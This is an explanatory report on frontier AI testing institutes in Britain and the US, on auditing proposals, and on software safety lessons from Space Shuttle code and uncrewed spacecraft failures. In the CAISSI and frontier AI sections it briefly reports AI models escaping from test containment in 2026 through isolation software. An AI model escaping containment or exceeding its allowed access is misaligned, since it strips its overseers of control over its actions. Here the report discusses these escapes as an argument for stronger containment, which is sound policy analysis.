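Britain and the United States have both set up government bodies to test frontier models. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the British one came out of a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The body opened that November as the AI Safety Institute and was later renamed the AI Security Institute.

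It has the better record of the two. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release and writing testing tools that safety groups around the world have adopted. Ten other countries have set up similar bodies. Its methods depend on early access to models, and in July 2026 a minister told Parliament that it was getting this access to leading companies' recent models.

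However, the institute has no legal power to demand that access. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. That same month Parliament's Business and Trade Committee (2026) told the institute's director that the committee's July request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months.

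In November the committee, by then called the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, published its findings. *Guardrails for growth* (2026) praises the institute's expertise but lists ten gaps in the country's protections. The government has no statutory right to see models and no power to halt a deployment, and companies have no duty to report incidents. If the institute judges a model dangerous, the developer can release it anyway.

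The British government has been slow to fill these gaps. It once promised to put the institute on a legal footing (SCL, *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*). In October 2026 it proposed a clause in a cybersecurity bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products (Smith, 2026, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*). But the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, has warned that an AI law could cut Britain off from the newest models, Constantin (2026) reported on 7 December in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*.

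Reynolds has a point, since most of the companies are American or Chinese and a country that compels access risks losing the product. There is also an argument for keeping the institute weak. *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, from the Tony Blair Institute, warns that making the weaker body a regulator would threaten its standing as a trusted technical body. The United States separated nuclear regulation from promotion for a related reason, but Congress gave the separate regulator the power to shut down reactors, and Britain has no such regulator for frontier models.

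The American body has had less money and unstable leadership. It is a unit of the Commerce Department, recently renamed from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of the center's parent institute now also runs the center on an acting basis.

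The center has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. By contrast, a federal agency crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets standards. AI companies are not the obvious obstacle, because OpenAI asked for more money and support for the center.

The center's independence is now in doubt. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three senior officials would answer to the White House's science director and national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. Critics fear political appointees could soften findings to please the industry, while others think closeness to the president could bring the center influence and money. The move does not prove interference, but outsiders cannot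 check for it while the center's findings stay secret. Thierer's warning about political decisions seems to apply to testing offices as well as to owners.

An agency limited to testing still faces danger, since the July escape began in a test. An agency that tests models for hacking skills must give them something to hack, so it needs containment about as strong as the developer's. CAISSI has to pay for that out of its $10 million.

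### Safety practices without the agency

Some engineers care less about who owns the models than about how the owners behave. Kroll and colleagues argue that safety depends on the whole organization, including its incentives, its reviews and how it treats people who bring bad news. They give examples of both private and public bodies failing in this way. When a test exposed a weakness in Silicon Valley Bank's bond holdings, its risk staff changed the model's assumptions. The Soviet state, which had no shareholders, rushed the construction of reactors and played down their flaws before Chernobyl.

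The US Navy's submarine record shows that safety discipline can prevent losses, and that an agency can abandon it under pressure. The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963. After losing the last of these, the Thresher, it started SUBSAFE, a program that checks the materials and work that keep water out of the hull. It has lost one submarine since, the Scorpion in 1968. The Navy had sent the Scorpion back to sea after cutting safety work from its overhaul to meet Cold War demands.

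Supervising a company does not guarantee safety either. Boeing told regulators that a new subsystem on its 737 MAX airliner was already proven on a military tanker. The subsystem worked differently on the airliner, the pilots did not know this, and two crashes killed 346 people. The Federal Aviation Administration had more power than either AI testing institute has, because it could have refused to certify the plane, but it relied heavily on what Boeing told it.

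If safety depends on habits, a company could in principle adopt an agency's habits without becoming part of one. Kroll and colleagues doubt that this would be simple, and warn against treating culture like an operating system that engineers can install. Many organizations appoint an official critic, but experiments on teams found that a devil's advocate has little effect when everyone knows that the dissent is an exercise. A critic needs independence, information, protection from retaliation and some power over the decision. Most importantly, the organization must have agreed beforehand to treat a warning as decisive, even at a loss. Kroll and colleagues write that safety reviewers at AI companies often have no veto. The same reasoning is a problem for those who want an agency in charge, because NASA's habits would not automatically survive a move into AI.

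Outside checks might make up for weak internal habits. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that private auditors examine AI companies the way accountants examine their finances. The auditors would see confidential information and look at the whole company, including its security, its safety decisions and the models it uses only internally. They would also check the company's claims against evidence, the step that failed with the 737 MAX.

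The proposal grades audits on four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the second, which the proposal recommends soon for the leading companies, auditors see more and judge the company as a whole. At the fourth, they could rule out any serious deception by the company. Nobody yet knows how to audit at the top two levels, so for now a company that meant to mislead might deceive even good auditors.

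Auditors also have a conflict of interest if the company they judge pays them. In the year before Enron collapsed, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned more from consulting for the company than from auditing it. Congress responded by creating a board to oversee auditors. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, which would use government-approved standards and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. They also want governments to require audits when buying AI. The scheme therefore needs some government involvement, though less than nationalization does.

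### Where the sides part

Parts of this argument are about values, such as who ought to own a powerful technology, and engineering records won't settle them. The sides also disagree about four matters of fact.

One question is whether an agency's discipline makes its software safe. Supporters cite Apollo and critics cite the Shuttle, but the Shuttle's two fatal accidents began with hardware failures, one in a rubber seal and the other in foam insulation. Better evidence would come from the code agencies have written and the spacecraft they have lost to software errors.

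The case for limiting agencies to testing assumes that independent testing can survive pressure from people who want a system quickly. CAISI's troubles are evidence against that assumption, though a tiny office with no law behind it is easy to pressure. The Pentagon has had independent testers with a legal mandate since the 1980s, so their record is better evidence.

Lockwood and the supporters of a public lab disagree about whether agencies can build frontier models. He said in 2024 that he would love to see a leading government supercomputer train a trillion-parameter model to completion, instead of running a few steps and writing a paper about it. The Energy Department's laboratories have the machines to attempt this.

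Finally, the engineers disagree about whether their old methods work for learned systems. Kroll and colleagues think AI's builders were wrong to stop writing down requirements. Brundage and colleagues borrow from accounting and product testing but expect an audit's conclusions to go out of date within days or weeks as a model changes. If the old methods do not work, an agency's long practice with them is worth much less and may even make officials overconfident.

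## Space Shuttle software: flight code that worked and launch control that was cancelled

NASA paid for two large software projects for the Space Shuttle. The flight software steered the vehicle from launch to landing and caused no crew deaths in 135 missions. The launch control software would have run the countdown from the ground, but NASA cancelled it in 2002 after spending $273 million and never used it to launch a Shuttle. By then one contractor, United Space Alliance, was working on both. The different outcomes suggest that an agency's discipline is not enough to produce good software.

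### How the flight software team worked

The Shuttle was unstable during ascent and descent, so a pilot or a computer had to correct it constantly. Andrew Klausman, a manager on the backup software, said in SLDinfo's *Two Aerospace Eras Cross* that losing control for 120 milliseconds could mean losing the vehicle. Four computers ran identical copies of the main program and compared their work every 3 to 4 milliseconds. According to the National Research Council's *Statistical Software Engineering* (1996), that program had about 420,000 lines, and another 1.4 million lines of support software helped build, test and simulate it. About 275 people worked on it. IBM wrote the program, and Loral and then United Space Alliance later took over the work.

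Each change began as a written proposal. A NASA control board ranked the proposals and chose which would go into the next release. *Space Shuttle GPCF* (Ogletree, 2001) gives the usual schedule at United Space Alliance. Writing the requirements and getting them approved took about nine months. Developers then spent ten months on design, code and their own tests, testers spent eight, and fitting the release to particular missions took another nine. A new release came out about once a year, so the team always had several under way.

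People inspected the work at each step. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) describes how each contractor kept its checkers under separate managers. A requirements group checked that the design did what NASA had asked for, and a programming group checked that the code followed the design. A test group ran the code against the requirements, and a build group made sure that only approved pieces went into the release.

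The testers had to treat any changed code as completely untested, write their tests from the requirements, and run every changed line. A change stayed open until colleagues had reviewed the tests and someone had signed a form. After delivery, NASA tested the release again for six to nine months while astronauts trained on it in a simulator.

When anyone found an error, the team removed it and looked for its root cause. It then identified which step of the process should have caught the error, repaired that step, and searched the rest of the program for similar errors. For each error, the team recorded the lines involved, how long the error had been there, and why nobody had noticed it.

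NASA relied on this process because testing could not establish that the software was reliable enough. Showing by tests alone that a program fails less than once in a billion hours would take one computer about 114,000 years. The team instead argued from its record that if people followed the same process on the next release, they could expect about the same quality. This argument holds only if the next release resembles the earlier ones.

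The Shuttle's flight software had a very good error record. Ogletree reports fewer than 0.1 errors per thousand changed lines over five years, and Hickey, Klausman and colleagues (2011), in *The Legacy of Space Shuttle Flight Software*, call the defect rate one of the lowest in the industry. Both papers come from the software's own makers, but outside researchers and investigators who examined the error records also found few dangerous errors in the later releases.

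### The bug that delayed the first launch

About 20 minutes before the first Shuttle was due to launch on 10 April 1981, its fifth computer failed to synchronize with the other four. The fifth computer carried a backup program, which Rockwell had written separately in case an error in IBM's program disabled all four main computers at once. *The "Bug" Heard 'Round the World* (1981), by John Garman, deputy chief of NASA's spacecraft software division, explains what went wrong.

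The backup stayed ready by listening to the data that the main computers fetched from the Shuttle's sensors. To protect it from a faulty main program, its designers had it stop listening wherever a fetch came at an unexpected time, so the two programs had to stay synchronized.

The first main computer the ground crew switched on set the timing by picking a start time slightly in the future, and nearly all later work was timed from it. The computers normally took the current time from the top entry in a queue of scheduled tasks, because four separate clocks would have differed slightly. The first computer had no scheduled tasks yet, so it could use its own clock.

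But its queue wasn't empty. About two years earlier, programmers had moved some setup work into a shared routine, which ran just before the calculation and left an entry in the queue. The entry's time was so close to the current time that it did no harm. A year later, programmers lengthened a delay in the routine to fix an unrelated overload. The entry's time was now far enough ahead that, one time in 67, the start time appeared to have already passed. When that happened, the operating system moved nearly all the work back by one cycle. A few tasks kept their original timing, including the one that fetched commands from the ground. Those fetches now came a cycle earlier than the backup expected, so it stopped listening.

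The 1-in-67 timing error occurred when NASA switched on the first computer, 30 hours before the scheduled launch. Engineers cleared it by restarting the computers, and the Shuttle launched two days late. They worked out the full cause about eight hours after liftoff. Before launch, they already knew how to test for the error and knew that it could not appear in mid-flight, which made launching without a full explanation less reckless.

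A test could catch the error only if it started both programs from scratch with a realistic model of the telemetry, and even then it would usually miss it. Most simulations skipped the full start-up to save money. One laboratory apparently saw the problem about four months before the launch, but nobody could reproduce it.

The backup helped cause the delay, because IBM had changed the main program's timing late in development to suit it. Garman reported that engineers were still arguing over whether the system was more reliable with a backup than without one. The backup also gave only partial protection, since Rockwell had worked from the same requirements as IBM and any mistake in them would be in both programs. No crew ever needed it, and the former astronaut Mike Mullane wrote in Amazing Stories (2015) that no one pressed the button to engage it on any of the 135 missions.

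Garman did not think stricter rules would have prevented the bug. He wrote that software theorists assume a project can finish its requirements before design and its design before coding, but he had almost never seen that happen. In his experience the work was "always iterative and incremental". He asked researchers for better ways to change software safely.

### Errors that could have killed a crew

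James Orr, who worked on the flight software for decades, estimates in *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors* (2015) that about 55 of the 2,764 errors found before the first flight could have killed a crew. The estimate is rough because nobody recorded how serious an error was until after that flight. He also lists seven more such errors that the team found only after the software had flown or, in one case, had come within seconds of flying.

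| Found | How | What would have triggered it | Would the backup have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1981 | Astronauts training in a simulator | Third engine fails 0.9 to 1.4 seconds after the second | Yes |
| July 1984 | IBM's analysis, then a hardware test | Two routines run in the same cycle (1 chance in 6) | Only within four seconds |
| March 1986 | IBM, checking code for new computers | Second engine fails within 1.5 seconds of a fuel-line switch | No |
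| April 1986 | IBM developers | Crew types an invalid number | Yes |
| July 1986 | IBM, testing code for new computers | Engines stop early, at a particular speed | Probably |
| October 1986 | Simulator run with a deliberate fault | A data fault while the crew reassigns computers | Yes |
| April 1988 | A subcontractor reading the code | Engine fails within 0.04 seconds of booster ignition | If the crew noticed in time |

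The 1981 error was a common-cause failure, the kind the backup existed to handle. The crew of the second flight was practicing an emergency landing in Spain when all four main computers froze. A routine had restarted before finishing its first run, jumped to a meaningless place in the program and trapped the computers in a loop. The backup took over after about ten seconds.

The team then followed its rule and searched for other routines that could be interrupted in the same way. The search should have found the error that surfaced in March 1986, which was also in the code for switching fuel lines. According to Orr, someone probably did examine the right variable in 1981 but dismissed the danger because the requirements for emergency landings were confusing. Even when the search led to the right variable, a person still had to judge whether the dangerous case could happen.

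Chance also played a part. On 26 June 1984, an engine problem stopped a launch six seconds before liftoff. The software for that flight had a 1 in 6 chance of mistiming the commands that release the boosters. IBM staff reported the risk a few weeks later, but engineers believed the hardware could handle the mistimed commands. A test in late August, hours before the next launch attempt, showed that it could not, and NASA delayed the launch for two days while programmers fixed the code.

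The team found the other five errors while the Shuttle was grounded after the Challenger accident. Three of them had been on board since the first flight. IBM used this time to audit the whole program for errors like those it already knew about, and testers and trainers looked harder at rare emergencies. After flights resumed in September 1988, nobody found another potentially fatal error in code that had already flown. However, Orr notes that more than 300 lesser errors remained at the time of the Challenger accident.

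In a later risk analysis quoted by Orr, NASA estimated the chance that a software error would destroy the Shuttle during ascent at 1 in 600 on the first flight and 1 in 4,400 near the end of the program. The estimated risk from all causes fell from 1 in 12 to 1 in 90. So the software was never the most dangerous part of the vehicle, but it reached its later reliability only after years of flying and the long halt that followed Challenger.

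### The dispute over independent checks

Before 1988, IBM was responsible for what NASA called independent verification of IBM's own software. Outside reviewers objected after Challenger, and in May 1988 NASA hired another company, Intermetrics, to do independent verification and validation (IV&V). By 1992 the Shuttle office had cut the team from 40 people to 24 and the functions it examined from 15 to 6. The office then planned to end the work by October, which would have saved $3.2 million out of about $100 million a year for the whole software effort.

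The office said that it would keep a strong IV&V team if its budget were unlimited, but that the process had matured and the money would reduce more risk elsewhere. NASA kept IV&V after a National Research Council committee led by the safety specialist Nancy Leveson concluded that the process was "not adequate without IV&V" and that ending the work would harm safety, both then and later.

One of the committee's reasons was that the contractors' own inspectors mostly checked that one document agreed with another, such as the code with the requirements, and rarely asked whether the requirements were right. In May 1992 this nearly spoiled a satellite rescue by the Shuttle Endeavour. A routine for calculating engine firings could not settle on an answer because its position data were more precise than the limits it compared them with. The crew completed the rescue using numbers sent up from the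 ground. The groups involved then blamed one another for the faulty requirement.

The inspectors also paid little attention to rare situations, although a study for NASA had found that these were the leading cause of errors discovered late in testing. Most of Orr's seven errors also involved rare situations. After four years of drafts, NASA still had no approved standard for software safety, because every part of the agency had to agree to one. The team also did not trace hazards to software requirements, which NASA's rules now require. The committee thought NASA was repeating a mistake from before Challenger by believing it could relax safety work once a program was flying regularly.

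Intermetrics wasn't fully independent either. The Shuttle office funded and directed it, and the board that managed software changes decided which functions it could examine. The committee wanted NASA to put IV&V outside the program, and in 1997 NASA moved management of IV&V to a separate center in West Virginia.

Zelkowitz and Rus (2004), in *Defect evolution in a product line environment*, later reviewed 777 issues that the IV&V team had raised between 1988 and 1999. Of the 164 serious ones, about half needed no change to the software and 80 led to proposed changes, 13 of them for problems that could have caused a disaster or a failed mission. IV&V cost $3.2 million a year for ten years, or about $400,000 for each of those 80 issues, which is cheap if even one of them would have killed a crew.

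The strongest-looking evidence for independent verification and validation (IV&V) is that nine errors of the most severe kind had flown before 1988 and only one flew afterwards, in code that never ran. IV&V probably helped to keep new errors out, but this comparison cannot show how much. The team found the last of Orr's seven errors in April 1988, a month before NASA signed the IV&V contract. The audits after Challenger had already cleaned up most of the old code, and from 1991 new computers let the team run far more tests.

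### What each line cost

The 1993 committee counted about 400,000 lines of code in the main program and 90,000 in the backup. NASA was spending $100 million a year on the software, or about $200 per line (a little over $450 in today's money). The spending covered requirements, tools, simulators and testing as well as programming.

Most lines stayed the same from year to year, though. Zelkowitz and Rus found that an average release in the 1990s altered about 45,000 lines, so NASA paid roughly $2,200 for each line it changed. At Ogletree's error rate, such a release would contain four or five errors.

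### Launch control at Kennedy Space Center

The Shuttle's countdowns ran on a system from the mid-1970s, and NASA tried twice to replace it. The first project began in 1989, but NASA cut its contract from $355 million to about $260 million in 1994, when budgets for the Shuttle and the space station fell. In 1996 NASA started a second project, the Checkout and Launch Control System. It planned to finish the system in five years for $206 million, use commercial products wherever possible and halve the cost of running launches.

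According to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Spaceport Command and Control System* (2016), the project soon fell behind. In August 2002 an internal team found that finishing it could take until 2005 and bring its total cost to $533 million. The new system might also cost $15 million a year more to run than the old one. NASA cancelled it the next month. A Kennedy spokesman said in Route Fifty's *NASA pulls plug on new launch system*, "That is just good management". United Space Alliance said the system was unlike anything built before and that unforeseen problems had come up.

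Nobody was hurt, and the spokesman had a point. The old system still worked and ran every countdown until the last Shuttle flight in 2011. Formal reviews exist partly to stop projects that can no longer meet their purpose. But the agency had already spent $273 million when the review took place, and it ran into the same trouble the next time.

NASA's next attempt at launch control software was the Spaceport Command and Control System, for the rocket and capsule it was building to return to the Moon. In 2012 NASA budgeted $117.3 million for the system through 2025. By 2016 the figure had risen 77 percent to $207.4 million, and the full version was 14 months late.

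The inspector general traced the trouble to a decision in 2006. NASA chose to combine the best parts of several commercial products using "glue-ware", code that joins them, rather than write the software itself or buy a finished product. The auditors compared this to assembling a car out of parts from several brands. Managers expected the joining to be easy, and they did not want to depend on one company that might fail or stop supporting its product. By January 2016 they had 2.5 million lines of glue-ware for nine products. By comparison, NASA had rebuilt the Hubble Space Telescope's control system from 30 products with about 500,000 lines.

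The auditors also blamed a "cultural legacy" of optimism and overpromising. By 2016 two companies that flew cargo to the space station were using commercial control software, but NASA's managers thought it was too late to switch. They agreed to an independent assessment only after they had delivered the software for the first mission. An outside review in 2013 had found the design generally sound, and the system eventually launched the Moon rocket on its first flight in November 2022.

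NASA's rules required the project's team to get an outside rating of its software process at the earliest stages, but the team took five years to earn one. Assessors had turned it down because, among other things, it had no documented process for building the software. For part of 2015, testers found new faults as fast as programmers fixed old ones. To save time and money, managers put off features such as automatic diagnosis of equipment failures, and admitted this could make it harder to react to surprises during a launch. They had also dropped the warning that tells controllers when a reading is out of date, but later restored it.

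### Why one worked and the other didn't

The flight software's requirements changed with new engines, new landing sites and new computers, but they changed in small steps, and one board decided on each step. A 1990s release altered about 6 percent of the core program. The launch control teams had to replace a whole system at once, and the Moon rocket's version had to serve ground equipment, a rocket and a spacecraft that other parts of NASA were still designing.

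The flight software was also small enough for its team to understand, with 275 people for 420,000 lines, or about one person for every 1,500 lines. Scarce memory helped keep it small. The computers could not hold the whole program at once, so NASA had to weigh every new function against the space it took. The launch control system's glue-ware alone was six times as long, and it connected products that the team had not written.

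Money also mattered. NASA funded the flight software at a high level for decades, and Ogletree says the team tuned its testing for quality rather than cost or schedule. The replacement launch systems had to save money. The newest one's entire 2012–2025 budget comes to about $83 per line of glue-ware, less than half of what NASA spent per line of flight software in a single year. This comparison is rough because it leaves out spending before 2012. The flight software workforce was less steady than its funding. In a 2010 presentation on the software's *Success Legacy*, Orr says morale and staffing were worst between 1993 and 1998, when aerospace companies were merging.

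The biggest difference may be that the flight software team was maintaining software while the others were building it. The flight software team also ran into trouble when it had to build something large. In 1999 NASA approved an addition that would let customers control their payloads from laptops, with the Shuttle's computers checking every hazardous command. It was at least five times the size of any set of updates to that part of the program in the previous seven years. Ogletree, whose colleagues were used to changing 2 or 3 percent of the code at a time, describes how extra requirements crept in and one module came out three times as complex as any before it. The team delivered the code two months late and with more errors than the testers had expected, though the testers caught many of them before release.

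So the same people, with the same process and customer, did worse when the job was new. They still did much better than the launch control teams. They were adding to a program they understood, and they had a working set of tests for it.

### What a frontier AI program would have

Of these conditions, money is the one a frontier AI program is most likely to have, at least for a while. Companies depend on investors for it, and agencies depend on Congress, which cut the first launch control project's parent programs halfway through. An agency could also have a single customer if it built a model only for its own use, but most supporters of a public lab want it to offer one to the public.

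Stable requirements are harder to get for a general-purpose model, which has no complete specification. It is also harder to change the program slowly, because training a new model from scratch replaces all the weights. NASA could argue that the next release would be about as good as the last because 94 percent of the core code was the same, but the developer of a model trained from scratch can't make that argument.

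Other parts of the program look much more like flight software, including the ordinary code a frontier lab needs to isolate models during tests, control who can copy the weights and record what the models do. Engineers can write strict requirements for this code, such as "no test machine can reach the internet", and it need not change much from one model to the next. The models that escaped from tests in 2026 got out through this kind of software. A team that worked like the Shuttle's could plausibly do better, though at a similar cost. But the Shuttle's engineers only had to worry about meeting rare conditions by accident, and an attacker looks for them on purpose.

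It is unclear whether the process scales to large new systems, partly because the team wrote hundreds of thousands of new lines only once, before 1981, when nobody was recording which errors were dangerous. A better test would be to build a large new system with this process and record every error's severity from the first day. The process would scale if errors stayed near 0.1 per thousand lines when most of the code was new, and the cost of each new line stayed near what NASA paid. The laptop project suggests that both would get worse, but it is a single case, and Ogletree gives no error rate or cost for it.

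NASA kept a measure for Shuttle software that would also be useful for AI models. For each release, it tracked the share of all errors eventually found that had been caught early in development. That share was 71 percent for the first of the ten releases that Zelkowitz and Rus studied and 87 percent for the last, although it rose and fell in between. An AI lab could track the share of serious flaws in each model that it found before release, and record which check should have caught each flaw. If the share rose from one model to the next, the lab would be learning as the Shuttle team did, but if it dropped whenever the lab trained a new model, the lessons would not be carrying over.

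## Spacecraft accidents in which software played a part

Some space projects took less care with their software than NASA took with the Shuttle's flight software, reusing old code, changing it in a hurry or leaving it to contractors. Leveson's *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* compares five uncrewed missions that went wrong between 1996 and 1999.

### Ariane 5

The European Space Agency (ESA) and the French space agency developed Ariane 5 to launch satellites. Its first flight, on 4 June 1996, lasted about 40 seconds.

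The rocket's main computer steered by swiveling the engine nozzles. It got the rocket's orientation from an inertial reference unit, a box of gyroscopes and accelerometers with its own computer. The rocket carried two of these units, with identical hardware and software. One was active and the other ran alongside it, ready to take over.

Before launch, a routine in the unit's software aligns it by working out which way is down and which way is north. The calculation makes sense only while the rocket stands still. On the older Ariane 4, engineers let the routine run for about 40 seconds after liftoff so that the ground crew could restart a countdown stopped in its last few seconds without repeating an alignment that took 45 minutes or more. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need the feature, but its builders kept it. According to the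 Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), they presumably thought it unwise to change software that worked.

The routine converted a number that grew with the rocket's horizontal speed to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4, and about 30 seconds after liftoff the number no longer fit. The backup unit shut down first, and the active unit followed about 0.05 seconds later for the same reason. The active unit then transmitted a diagnostic pattern. The main computer treated it as flight data and swung the nozzles as far as they would go to correct a turn that had not happened. The air tore the rocket apart, which triggered its self-destruct system.

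The programmers had looked for this kind of error and found seven variables that could overflow. They protected four and left three unprotected to keep the unit's computer below 80 percent of its capacity. They judged that those three were physically limited or had a large margin, which was true of the fatal one on Ariane 4. The specification required the unit to report any such error, save its state and shut down. That rule makes sense for a random hardware fault, because a healthy second unit can take over. Here both units were healthy, but they shut down because of an error in a number nobody needed, and the rocket was lost. The board recommended that sensors keep sending their best estimate instead.

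The supplier could have exposed the error on the ground by putting a unit on a turntable and feeding it the accelerations of a simulated Ariane 5 flight. But the project's partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so the supplier had no requirement to test against. The board did not explain why they agreed to this.

The rocket's builders also ran many simulations of complete flights, and planned to connect real inertial units to them. In 1992 they decided to simulate the units in software instead, partly because the real units had already passed their own tests and partly because the laboratory's electronics could not match the units' precision. The board called these arguments technically valid, but thought proving the whole system worked mattered more than precision. After the accident, engineers ran the real software with the real trajectory, and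 it failed in the same way.

### Mars Climate Orbiter

NASA launched the Mars Climate Orbiter in December 1998 to study the planet's weather. Spinning wheels held the spacecraft steady. Sunlight pressing on its lopsided solar panel made the wheels gradually speed up, so small thrusters had to fire while the wheels slowed down. Each firing also nudged the spacecraft off course. Navigators at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission for NASA, had to allow for every nudge.

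NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in September 1999 as it arrived at Mars. The *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) traced the loss to a file of thruster data produced by ground software from the contractor, Lockheed Martin. The file's specification called for newton-seconds, but the numbers were in pound-seconds. Navigators using the file therefore underestimated the effect of each thruster firing on the spacecraft's path by a factor of 4.45. They had aimed to pass 226 kilometers above Mars, but the spacecraft came within about 57 kilometers, and it could not have survived below 80.

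Leveson relays the developers' account of how the unit error happened. They had reused software from an earlier orbiter, Mars Global Surveyor, and replaced its thruster equation because the new spacecraft's thrusters were a different size. The old equation included the conversion from pounds to newtons, but nobody had labeled it clearly in the code. The manufacturer supplied the new equation in pounds, and the developers inserted it without the conversion.

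Acceptance testing should have caught this by comparing the file with a separate hand calculation, but that calculation contained the same mistake. During the flight, formatting errors made the file unusable for four months, and tests of the repaired version checked only that it could be transferred between computers. Within a week of starting to use the file in April 1999, the navigators saw signs that it understated the nudges. They could not measure the error well because most of the thrust was at right angles to their line of sight. They also did not know that the spacecraft was calculating the nudges correctly and sending the results to Earth.

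The navigators raised their doubts by email instead of through the formal system for reporting problems. Shortly before arrival, the team discussed an extra maneuver to raise the orbit, but nobody had prepared for one.

### Mars Polar Lander

NASA lost a second spacecraft from the same project, the Mars Polar Lander, on 3 December 1999. It sent no data while landing, so investigators had to infer the cause.

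The lander had to cut its engines within 50 milliseconds of touching the ground, or it might tip over. A magnetic sensor on each of its three legs signaled contact. Engineers knew that the sensors also gave a brief false signal when the legs unfolded, high above the ground, but the software requirements did not mention this, so the programmers wrote no code to ignore it. The program started reading the sensors early, to avoid a sudden jump in the computer's workload, and probably recorded the false signal as a landing. When the program began acting on the sensor data at 40 meters, it would have switched off the engines, and the lander would have hit the ground at 22 meters per second (about 50 miles per hour).

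The team had run tests that could have revealed the flaw, but found wiring errors in the setup and never repeated the necessary tests after fixing them. Apparently nobody at the software reviews knew about the false signals. Premature shutdown remains the most likely explanation, though SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* lists other causes that JPL's review board considered plausible, including ground too rough for the lander's design.

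### The Milstar satellite

On 30 April 1999 the US Air Force launched a Milstar military communications satellite on a Titan rocket with a Centaur upper stage. The satellite and rocket together cost over $1.2 billion. Centaur's software included a filter that smoothed measurements of the stage's roll rate. The satellite's manufacturer had decided years earlier that it did not need the filter, but the team kept it for consistency.

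A Lockheed Martin engineer found that the electronic file containing the filter's constants no longer existed, and typed five of them into another file by hand. One should have been −1.992476, but the engineer entered −0.1992476. With that value the filter reduced every measurement of roll to about zero. The steering software therefore received no sign that Centaur was rolling and kept sending the wrong corrections. Centaur tumbled, used up the fuel for its small thrusters and left the satellite in a useless orbit.

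One engineer compared a printout of the constants with the original list, but the two used different number formats and the engineer missed the error. Quality assurance staff checked only that the form had the right signatures. At the IV&V contractor, one office checked the design of the constants and another tested the software with default values. Both offices did the work the contract required, but neither tested the constants that would be used in flight.

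The error was visible before launch. A week beforehand, an engineer at Cape Canaveral noticed that the roll readings had changed and left a voice message for colleagues in Denver, who attributed the change to an expected update. On launch day, the instruments were not sensing the Earth's rotation. Another engineer tested the gyroscopes, but the test used the default constants and showed nothing wrong.

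### SOHO

ESA and NASA jointly run SOHO, a solar observatory. After its two-year main mission ended in 1998, the flight team rewrote some of the spacecraft's commands to save money and reduce wear on the gyroscopes. The new sequence spun down one of them, Gyro A, but omitted a command that had to follow each spin-down. The person who made the change did not know about that command, which someone had described in an email. According to NASA's *Million Mile Rescue* (2013), the fault-detection setting on Gyro B was also wrong by a factor of twenty.

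On 25 June 1998 SOHO went into an emergency mode. The operators misjudged which gyroscope was at fault and switched off the good one. The spacecraft spun out of control and lost contact with Earth, and engineers took about four months to recover it.

The team had tested each change separately in a simulator, but never all of them together. Nobody had updated the simulator to match the software on the spacecraft. A simulation of the new schedule revealed a problem, but the team started using the new procedures while engineers were still analyzing it. The operators had complained for four years that their screens made the spacecraft's data hard to interpret. SOHO stored a record of its state just before each emergency. That record would have shown the operators which gyroscope was working, but they had no usable way to display it.

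### Did the parts meet their specifications?

Leveson argues that in software accidents, every component usually does what its designers intended, but the combination is disastrous. She thinks this describes all five cases, "except perhaps" Milstar.

Ariane 5 fits it best, because the supplier delivered what the specification asked for and both inertial reference units shut down as required. Mars Polar Lander fits too, if investigators were right that its engines shut down too early.

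Milstar is an exception because its software did not meet its specification. The design documents gave one value for the filter, and the flight tape had another. Comparing the two is ordinary verification, and a careful comparison would have caught the error. Someone could argue that the software did meet its specification, since the filter worked correctly with the number it had and the steering software worked correctly with the filter's output. By that standard no program could ever break its specification, because every program follows its own instructions.

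The Climate Orbiter is also an exception, though Leveson does not treat it as one. She mentions a journalist's claim that JPL never specified the units, but NASA's investigators found a written specification that required metric units. SOHO falls in between. ESA (1998) reported that nothing on board had malfunctioned, but the ground commands left out a step the spacecraft needed.

At least two of the five losses began with a clear departure from a written specification, so Leveson's claim is too broad. Her related point about redundancy holds up better, because backup hardware would not have helped in any of these cases. A second Centaur computer, for example, would have loaded the same wrong constant.

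### From oversight to insight

In the 1990s NASA changed how it supervised contractors, from "oversight" to "insight". Under oversight, the agency's engineers check a contractor's work along the way and tell the contractor how to do much of it. Under insight, the agency sets objectives, leaves the methods to the contractor and monitors the results. The Air Force was making the same change on the Titan program.

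Insight could in principle free the agency's engineers to concentrate on the riskiest work, but according to Leveson, both agencies mostly cut staff and budgets without deciding who would take over the departing employees' tasks. NASA's investigators of the Climate Orbiter accident described "far fewer resources devoted to contract monitoring". JPL had almost no oversight of Lockheed Martin's work on the spacecraft's subsystems.

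On the Titan program, the Air Force had halved its support for monitoring software since 1994 and had no permanent staff working on Centaur's software, which it considered mature and stable. Engineers at the launch site had no plan that assigned the remaining tasks, so they used their own judgment about what to check. As a result, several people noticed the strange roll readings, but none had a duty to pursue them. The accident board could not find anyone responsible for the software process as a whole.

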